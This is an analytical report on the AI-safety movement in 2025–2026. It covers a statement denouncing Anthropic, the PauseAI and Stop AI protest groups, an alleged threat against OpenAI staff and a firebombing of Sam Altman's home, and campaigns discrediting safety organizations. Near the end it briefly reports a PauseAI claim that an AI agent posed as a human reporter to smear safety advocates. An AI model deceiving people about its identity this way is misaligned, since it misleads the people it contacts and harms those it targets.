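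None of the prominent signatories on the website is listed as working for METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI or Coefficient Giving. Their absence doesn't prove disagreement, since the website displays only a fraction of the names and many organizations avoid joint statements on principle. But some had practical reasons not to sign. Evaluators could lose access to Anthropic's models. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund the field, also invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. An institute hoping for some of the donations Anthropic's founders have promised would have to weigh them against any benefit of signing.

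METR had made a narrower criticism a month earlier, in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risks from Anthropic's models. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was currently low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR had seen evidence withheld from the public, and it was judging only one document, so Anthropic could respond by improving the next report. Anthropic could answer the label "not a safe AI company" only by disputing it or changing the company itself.

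Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the statement point by point. At the stock exchange the next day, Amodei said that the company had been obsessed with safety from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by proving that a careful company could also succeed commercially. This defends its strategy but doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promises to pause.

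No safety organization is on record as opposing the statement, but some people in the field had more mixed views of the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had argued in October that Anthropic could be the best available company and still not good enough. He credited it with taking bold stands that did it real harm. He also criticized a leaked bill it had drafted, because the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

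The statement had no visible effect on the sale of shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. NPR had reported the share price on the day the statement appeared, so investors had almost no time to react. The company's value fell toward $1 trillion by the end of November, but critics can't attribute that fall to the statement without ruling out everything else that moves the price of a new and very expensive stock.

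Safety researchers choosing an employer, or officials deciding whether Anthropic speaks for AI safety, may have been a more important audience for the statement than investors, and might have taken it more seriously. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI, and Coxon was one of the speakers. The number of safety researchers who turn down jobs at Anthropic over the next year would be better evidence of the statement's effect than the share price.

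### When an act helped others and when it hurt them

| Act | Who decided | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Lawmakers discussed a pause, but no company paused | GPT-4 had just come out |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Heads of government and officials used it; a summit produced a declaration | Sunak had already met company heads, and the letter had come first |
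| Altman's removal, November 2023 | Four directors | Altman returned within days, and critics blamed effective altruism | Bankman-Fried's conviction two weeks earlier |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Coxon | Over 115 million views and responses from both parties in Congress | AI break-ins, data centers, other news that day and chance |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Over 1,000 signatures, but a record sale of shares | The share price was already set |

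The amount of consultation doesn't predict how these acts turned out. The Future of Life Institute consulted leading researchers and nonprofit directors but still got a mixed reception. Coxon consulted few people, as far as is known, and reached the largest audience.

Whether other people could add their support afterward seems to have mattered more. Hubinger could confirm what Coxon had written, and von der Leyen could quote the 2023 sentence, because both could read the exact words. Nobody outside the boardroom could vouch for the reasons for Altman's dismissal, because the directors hadn't given them. Supporters of AI safety had to defend a decision they didn't understand or distance themselves from it, and opponents were free to guess at the reasons. A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors, because hundreds of employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares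 that depended on the company's survival. But effective altruism would have been harder to blame if the public had known in the first week that much of the evidence came from Murati and Sutskever.

An act could also help one part of the field while hurting another. Coxon's resignation made extinction a respectable subject for senators. This suited organizations that already talked about it, but left people like Lambert worried that nobody would listen to a milder case. The pause letter drew European lawmakers' attention to AI risk but angered researchers whose paper it cited. Critics who say that such acts "set back AI safety" usually mean their own part of the field.

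Each action that drew a response came when officials or voters were already paying attention to AI. The European Parliament was considering an AI bill when the letter arrived, Sunak had begun talking to company heads before the statement, and voters were angry at the AI industry before Coxon resigned. Public warnings may mostly work by giving officials a reason to do sooner, or more openly, what they were already considering. If so, a group can't expect the same result from repeating the warning when officials have nothing under way.

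In some of these cases, before-and-after surveys like Social Change Lab's would have provided better evidence cheaply. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety chose when to publish, so they could have asked a few hundred congressional aides and donors beforehand how much they trusted METR, PauseAI and several other groups, then asked the same people again a month later.

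## Threats and violence by people linked to protest groups

In April 2026, police arrested a man for allegedly throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and it emerged that he had posted on PauseAI's public forum. Five months earlier, OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat by a cofounder of Stop AI. No organization decided on either act, whereas the Center for AI Safety chose when to denounce Anthropic. A rule about consulting other groups first would therefore not have prevented either incident, though other groups still had to deal with the consequences.

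### Three groups that are easy to confuse

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's pause letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder. A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By early 2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and hundreds of people joined a London march it helped organize. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, for about ten years, now runs PauseAI.

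PauseAI US is a separate organization with three employees. Its founder, Holly Elmore, is an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare. Both organizations want to halt the development of the most advanced AI and reject breaking the law to do it. They march, collect signatures and meet lawmakers.

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement about lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, according to UnHerd, and shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and began protesting at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of one office. That November, a member of Stop AI's legal defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theater. A few weeks later Reichstadter was in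 jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. According to UnHerd, he had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes; Stop AI says it removed him. People still often count the strike among the group's protests. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him because a company could so easily ignore it. He later helped organize a Stop the AI Race demonstration that brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's offices in March 2026, according to Futurism. PauseAI members took part.

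People who follow these groups closely can tell them apart by their attitude to the law, but most others see several small organizations with nearly the same name and demand. Some people have also been involved in more than one of the groups. In the fracking experiment by Dasch and colleagues, the peaceful group and the violent one also shared a past, and the peaceful group gained little from the comparison.

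### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 Kirchner, then 27, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute. Another member remembered Kirchner saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said it had blocked his access to its funds, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Members later said their first call to the police had no result. Then Kirchner missed a court hearing over his February arrest, and members who went to his apartment found it unlocked and empty. The group also warned AI companies' security staff.

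Shortly before 4 a.m. on November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. Jacobine (2025), in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, shared a WIRED report that quoted the company's internal message, which described him as "from StopAI". A senior member of the security team told staff that there was no sign of an active threat, but the company still advised them to remove their badges when leaving and avoid wearing clothes with its logo.

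No attack followed. About two weeks later, Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported that police still feared he might target OpenAI's employees, and that his friends feared for his safety. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. The public evidence does not show whether he ever had a weapon or meant to use one.

PauseAI had parted with Kirchner over a much milder kind of lawbreaking, but it also issued a statement condemning violence. WIRED's article, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, had named PauseAI, Stop AI and a group called No AGI as organizers of protests outside AI companies. Within days, Transformer questioned whether AI safety should try to become a mass movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told the publication that violence in particular "can bring the whole movement down", because people come to see all of it as tarnished.

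### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb.

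According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), officers found the accused carrying kerosene, a lighter, incendiary devices, and a document about AI and "our impending extinction". The document's writer allegedly said that anyone who urged others to kill had to "lead by example". Prosecutors say the document also listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

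State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. They said he could face between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

The accused's lawyers dispute that account. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The accused pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (Associated Press, 2026). On July 8 a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Ward said that day that the accused had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack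 and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could make him eligible for a treatment program instead of prosecution, but the defense was not asking for that. No court had yet ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege.

The groups themselves have supplied most of what the public knows about his links to them.

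| Group | Contact with the accused | Role in the group |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 34 messages in about two years on its public server on Discord, a chat platform; one warning from moderators | None; he joined no campaigns and attended no events |
| PauseAI US | None known, apart from PauseAI's public server | None |
| Stop AI | A short exchange on its public forum several months before the attack | None |

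According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages, about one every three weeks, on a server with more than 2,000 members. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. PauseAI did not say which one. Goldman quotes a post from December 3, 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could refer to a violent attack or a protest march.

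On Stop AI's forum, the accused introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum.

Although both groups had good reason to play down these links, a false count of the posts would have been a foolish risk, because other users of the public forums could have seen them and the FBI was investigating. PauseAI also volunteered the awkward detail that, after the attack, a moderator who was banning the accused began to delete his messages, as was usual with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. If the moderator had finished, PauseAI could have looked as if it were hiding evidence, and its other statements would have been harder to believe.

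### The dispute over who is responsible

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed and criticized these groups, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize young, anxious people even if it never mentions violence. She argued that nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action when well-known figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore tells activists how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects that Elmore keeps escalating the rhetoric even though Kirchner's case was already a warning.

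The argument has some merit. A person who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone can make a moral case for stopping them by any means, and the document police found appears to contain one. The warnings could have this effect even if they are true.

One attack is poor evidence of how much talk of extinction increases violence. Suppose that hostility to AI companies would lead to an average of one such attack in a given period without that talk, and two with it. The talk would then raise the chance of at least one attack only from 63% to 86%, so a single attack does little to show whether the talk is dangerous. The accused's alleged psychosis makes his motives even harder to interpret, because someone with psychosis might have fixated on another subject if he had never heard of AI risk.

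Under this claim, people well outside protest groups also share the blame. Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A young person frightened by AI in 2026 could have got the idea from a protester's placard, from Altman, or from safety researchers at Anthropic.

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book about anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaigners. He says the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to how employers were introducing machines. He therefore recommends engaging with people who oppose AI. Other specialists put some of the blame on the technology's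 promoters. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) describes their concern that people may become desperate if they keep hearing that AI will disrupt their lives and nobody can stop it.

PauseAI makes a stronger claim, that organized protest makes violence less likely. It argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without a peaceful movement some of them would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman much the same. Both have an interest in believing this, but the idea is reasonable. It also conflicts with Weiss-Blatt's view less than it first seems to, because the same group could frighten many people and then calm most of them down.

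Neither case settles whether PauseAI is right. Moreno-Gama found two nonviolent organizations but took no part in the activities of either. He resembles the isolated person PauseAI has in mind, but his case also shows how little a public forum can do for such a person. Stop AI's firm answer kept talk of violence off its forum, but it may also have ended the only conversation in which a member could have tried to change his mind or noticed that he was unwell.

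Kirchner, by contrast, had helped found his group and had worked in it for more than a year, which suggests that organized nonviolence does not reliably restrain people. But his colleagues noticed the change in him, called the police and warned the companies, which nobody would have done for a man acting alone. Membership may therefore help more with noticing a danger than with preventing it.

Hours after the attack, Altman wrote in a blog post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

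### What changed for other organizations

News coverage connected the attack to organizations that had nothing to do with it. The Associated Press story named PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, though mainly to report that both had condemned the violence. Some online commentators called the accused a "PauseAI activist". Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed she faced questions about someone who had attacked Altman's home. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared".

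Headlines could extend the association beyond protest groups. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an earlier version of the Associated Press story published by Fortune, called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline. "Doomer" is a common and usually unflattering word for anyone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, including many researchers who have never been to a protest. But none of these stories mentions METR, Redwood Research or FAR.AI, and ABC7's report on the July hearing names no advocacy group. Nobody seems to have counted how often each organization appeared in the coverage overall, and a handful of articles can't show that.

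Also, no poll appears to have asked about any of these groups both before and after the attack. PauseAI reported in the summer that around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Without the figures for the months before April, it is unclear whether that was a rise, a fall or no change.

The evidence on access to lawmakers is indirect. Elmore didn't mention any canceled meetings when Goldman interviewed her within days of the attack. Five months later, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a senator still promised a bill to pause AI development, which is close to what PauseAI wants. In November, the leaders of better-known organizations still signed the statement against Anthropic alongside the heads of PauseAI and PauseAI US. But the attack might have lost PauseAI some meetings that nobody has reported.

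The most concrete change is in AI companies' security measures, but it is hard to say how much of that change these incidents caused. Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* in September 2026 that Anthropic watches for protests near its offices and executives and reports threats to the police. The company told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to follow worrying behavior over time. One of its job advertisements listed activism, along with terrorism and crime, among the threats a new analyst would investigate. Peaceful PauseAI members could reasonably object to activism being listed as a threat.

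Some of this began before either incident. In an interview recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said that an hour's warning of a protest in 2024 had let the company take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Anthropic may well have expanded its monitoring because of Kirchner and the attack on Altman, but it didn't answer Boguslaw's questions. Outside researchers don't seem to have lost access because of the closer monitoring of activists. In October 2026, METR reviewed evidence about Anthropic's models that the company had withheld from the public.

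### PauseAI's shortage of money

PauseAI was running out of money in 2026, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that the attack drove donors away. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal published about two months after the attack, Matilda da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI had enough money to last until October, and they did not blame the attack. PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year, and needed $300,000 a year to keep going. With more money, they planned to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI would never again be one grant away from closing.

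PauseAI UK had a separate problem. The international organization had been paying its costs of about £100,000 a year. Miller, who leads the British group, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that PauseAI was now asking national groups to raise their own money and that its support would end in June. That policy change is enough to explain the funding gap. Showing that the attack made things worse would require finding donors who withdrew because of it, or a fall in donations after April that the groups' earlier difficulties couldn't explain.

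Commenters on the appeal gave other reasons for hesitating. One hadn't donated because PauseAI had no presence in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI. Another thought PauseAI had a poor reputation, since a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence had attracted much wider support than PauseAI's similar one. PauseAI replied that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024, about 85 times PauseAI's average yearly budget. It added that people such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from its campaigns to protect their position in the middle ground.

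The clearest spillover in that discussion came from Elmore's posts on X rather than from violence. A commenter who objected to her personal attacks on him and others there said he would not give PauseAI a dollar while it shared a name with PauseAI US, which she heads, and glossed over how closely the two had once been linked. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, liked many of them and became more interested in donating to PauseAI US. These are only two people, but they said directly how an organization's conduct affected their willingness to donate to it or to another group. No one has documented such an effect for the firebombing.

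### Contrast or assimilation

The public record suggests assimilation more than contrast. After each incident, journalists and commentators grouped PauseAI with people whose methods it rejected, and it spent time explaining that it was not involved. There is no comparable sign of contrast, such as a donor or lawmaker who warmed to PauseAI because it looked reasonable beside an arsonist. But such a reaction would be easy to miss, because a congressional aide who met Elmore's volunteers that week and found them polite and well informed would have had no reason to tell a reporter.

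The association also seems to have been much weaker for groups less connected to the violence. It was strongest for Stop AI, whose cofounder had allegedly made threats, and Sizemore said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack on Altman. PauseAI came next because of the messages on its server. News coverage mentioned the Future of Life Institute as a group that condemned the attack. Research institutes show no visible effect in either direction. This fits the experiments, in which radical action damaged the activists far more reliably than it damaged separate organizations.

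The experiments are an imperfect guide to this case because the radicals in them belonged to named groups with plans. Many people may think a lone man in a mental health crisis represents nobody, in which case the attack would produce neither contrast nor assimilation. A trial could change that, because prosecutors would probably present the accused's writings about extinction as evidence of his motive. Some jurors and newspaper readers would then first hear of PauseAI in connection with the firebomb attack.

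## How opponents connect organizations and how organizations try to stay separate

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, some commentators called the accused a PauseAI activist, although he had only posted on its server. They may not have meant PauseAI any harm, but people who oppose AI regulation have a reason to draw such links deliberately. If an official believes that a dozen organizations are one, an opponent can discredit them all by discrediting the least popular. The organizations can answer by showing how they differ, but many of them share funders and former colleagues, so the accusation usually has some basis in fact.

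### Who paid for the AI fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon about a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention toward the risk of extinction and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

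The public had good reason to want to know this, since congressional staff help write laws. But the funding didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill to please a donor, and Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a different set of congressional AI fellows. Together, the two articles describe a Congress that was short of technical staff and let outsiders pay for them. Someone who read only the first article could conclude that one network had captured AI policy.

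The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* has since traced similar links in state politics. It examined Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that support AI bills in Republican states. Nick Beckstead, who runs the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats. The two groups replied that they work with both parties.

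The article describes Beckstead's career accurately, but it connects one of the bills to "the Left" only through the bill's supporter, the supporter's former employer, that employer's donor and the donor's party. These connections don't help readers judge what the bill would do. The Secure AI Project doesn't name its donors, which made the story more damaging because readers could guess who they were.

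### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena can legally demand information that an organization could refuse to give a journalist, such as who funds it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas from the company and considered them overly broad and intimidating. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company and had challenged OpenAI's plan to restructure.

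In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that Calvin received two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. According to a news report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode and any communications between Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to recruit for a takeover bid. Calvin said no such documents existed.

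Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know about any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Decoder reports that he also called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure and pointed out that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin. He denied that the company had opposed SB 53, the California safety law that Encode supported. One of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, told the San Francisco Standard that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe Encode's staff simply cared about the issue.

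OpenAI had a fair reason to question Encode, which had taken a side in the case, but less reason to question the others. According to Particle News, six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, yet subpoenas that reporters reviewed sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg. Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, denied that Musk had funded them.

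A subpoena is costly even for a group that has done nothing wrong. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) notes that Tyler Johnston, who received one that August, was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Recipients also reported that insurers had turned them down. The prospect of legal bills is enough for an insurer to refuse cover, even if it doesn't believe the accusation. The tactic also had a downside for OpenAI, since some of its own employees publicly questioned it.

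### The backlash after Coxon's resignation

Within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, senior American officials had attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, who oversees the department's research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organizations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

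In 2025, Sacks complained about the effective altruism movement's "propaganda money." Fortune (2025) pointed out that only some of the organizations associated with the movement wanted heavy regulation or a pause. The movement is also an easy target for a Republican administration, since 70% of its followers leaned left in a 2024 survey cited by Forlini (2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) argues that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to new laws.

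Other critics alleged a coordinated campaign. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had long believed in AI doom and had timed his warning with an organized network's support. Coxon did arrange newspaper coverage in advance, and he may well have had help. But a person can plan publicity for a sincere warning, and Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

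Johnston, the watchdog founder whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, investigated the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also helped draw attention to METR.

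Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of the criticism. He named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and two groups he described as industry-affiliated, Innovation Council Action and Leading the Future. He also listed the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and said it had ties to Innovation Council Action.

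Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs Innovation Council Action, and that Sacks publicly welcomed its launch in March 2026. The group said it had $100 million to spend, but almost three months later Transformer could find no record of any election spending. The group's video praising American AI companies had 15 views. It did have an active X account, which is where Johnston was looking. Because the group doesn't have to name its donors, outsiders can't check how much of its money comes from AI companies.

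Johnston added the caveat that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk and that they deserve skepticism too. He also noted that some of the commentators he studied had uncertain links to the industry, and several prolific ones had no known links. A few were left-wing critics who thought fears about AI were industry hype.

He selected accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. The surge in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, because people who dislike AI safety would post more during a week when many people were discussing it. Coxon's supporters presumably posted more that week too, and counting their posts in the same way would have shown whether the critics' surge was unusual.

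Matching text would be stronger evidence. Model Republic, which published Johnston's article, had looked for such matches in January 2026, when about a dozen conservative influencers suddenly attacked a bill on AI chip exports. Its article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that two of them had made the same rare typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which suggests they copied from a common source. Model Republic still said it didn't know whether anyone had paid them.

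That January article ended with a note on behalf of The Midas Project, which Johnston runs. The group campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies, which gives him a reason to interpret the counts in his September analysis as he did, though it doesn't make them wrong.

His group is also the source of much of the other evidence about covert campaigns against AI safety. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes anonymous accounts tied to people connected with Leading the Future, and credits The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a reporter who contacted PauseAI about "anti-AI radicalism" and turned out to be an AI agent, and credits Model Republic. Obsolete cites Lorenz for the claim that marketing agencies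 offered influencers $5,000 a video to promote an industry group's warnings about China, and cites Johnston for a related claim. The claims may all be true, but the articles rely on overlapping sources, so counting them as independent confirmation would overstate the evidence.

It isn't clear whether the backlash worked. Johnston thought it was working in many ways because the White House had taken it up. Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't show a change, though, and the resignation had made people pay more attention to AI. By mid-October, political committees favoring AI safety were a major source of campaign money. Hashim and Irwin also report that a new body called the Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI risk and put Michael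 in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. Officials can apparently attack the people who warn about a danger while starting to prepare for it. No survey has measured how the attacks affected the standing of METR or any other organization.

### What a funding link can show

METR's case shows how a critic can start with a real financial interest and reach a false statement in a few steps. During the backlash, Bass (2026) said on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for Congress to investigate.

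| Step in Bass's argument | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares worth $500 million into Good Ventures, his foundation, and they are now worth over $7.7 billion | Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic, and its value rose so steeply that the figures are plausible |
| Good Ventures is the main funder of the organizations around Anthropic | Roughly right for AI safety philanthropy as a whole, but this doesn't establish how much any one group depends on it |
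| METR can't afford to harm Anthropic | Bass gives no example of METR protecting the company |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | Doesn't follow, because a grant from a shareholder's foundation is not a payment from the company |

The first two steps describe a conflict of interest that deserves disclosure. A foundation that owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and its grantees know this. Coefficient's policy of donating AI shares to a malaria charity covers only shares that Coefficient acquires, so it doesn't remove the conflict.

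One test of the third step's prediction came soon afterward, in October, when METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report a month before the company listed its shares. An evaluator that had to avoid upsetting investors would have published the review in a different month or worded it differently. The test isn't conclusive, since METR also agreed that the current risk was low, which investors would have liked to hear.

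Some of the other attacks on METR had little to do with its work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither objection shows whether METR measures AI models accurately, which a critic could check by examining its methods or repeating its tests.

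Large totals can also mislead. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article based on a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. In a passage about people warning of AI doom, the article said that a network of donors centered on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion. But Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and its AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 totaled $519 million, less than a tenth of that figure. The article also said that donors had given $611 million to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations, and that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. A hurried reader could easily think that the $611 million had gone to Democrats. Pixel Envy called the presentation deceptive.

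A fair account of a funding link would give the size of the grant, its share of the recipient's budget and a decision it might have influenced. It would also apply the same standard to groups on the other side. Scribner's article mentions some of the links that critics use, including Open Philanthropy's $30 million donation to OpenAI, without presenting them as proof of a conspiracy. It also notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

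### What organizations can do about it

Condemning violence quickly takes little effort and has the best evidence behind it. Transformer reported that after the firebombing, PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". In the Austrian climate experiment, distancing worked much better for moderates than endorsing the radicals, though the researchers didn't test silence. But a statement also puts the organization's name in the story, as happened to the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI had to respond because people were already connecting it with the accused. If a research institute that nobody had mentioned had denied a connection, it would have risked leading people to suspect one.

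Expelling a member sends a stronger signal but gives up any influence the group had over that person. Stop AI had expelled Sam Kirchner, yet OpenAI's security staff still described him as "from StopAI". Stop AI began with people Elmore had removed from PauseAI. Nobody seems to have measured whether an expulsion changes outsiders' opinion of the group.

A separate name can prevent honest confusion, which was one reason Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't stop people from connecting an organization to its past. In 2026, Scribner still introduced Coefficient by its old name, and the Washington Examiner wrote that Open Philanthropy had "rebranded".

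A new name can also look like an attempt to hide who founded a group. Humans First campaigns about AI among conservatives, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its founding document. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* traced its incorporation to people from the AI safety field and called it a fake grassroots movement. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* then brought the charge to a much larger audience, reporting the Dossier writer's view that people from the Center for AI Safety had created a "Trojan horse". The founders' backgrounds don't prove that the group's conservative supporters are insincere, but The Dossier would have had less to expose if the founders had announced those backgrounds themselves.

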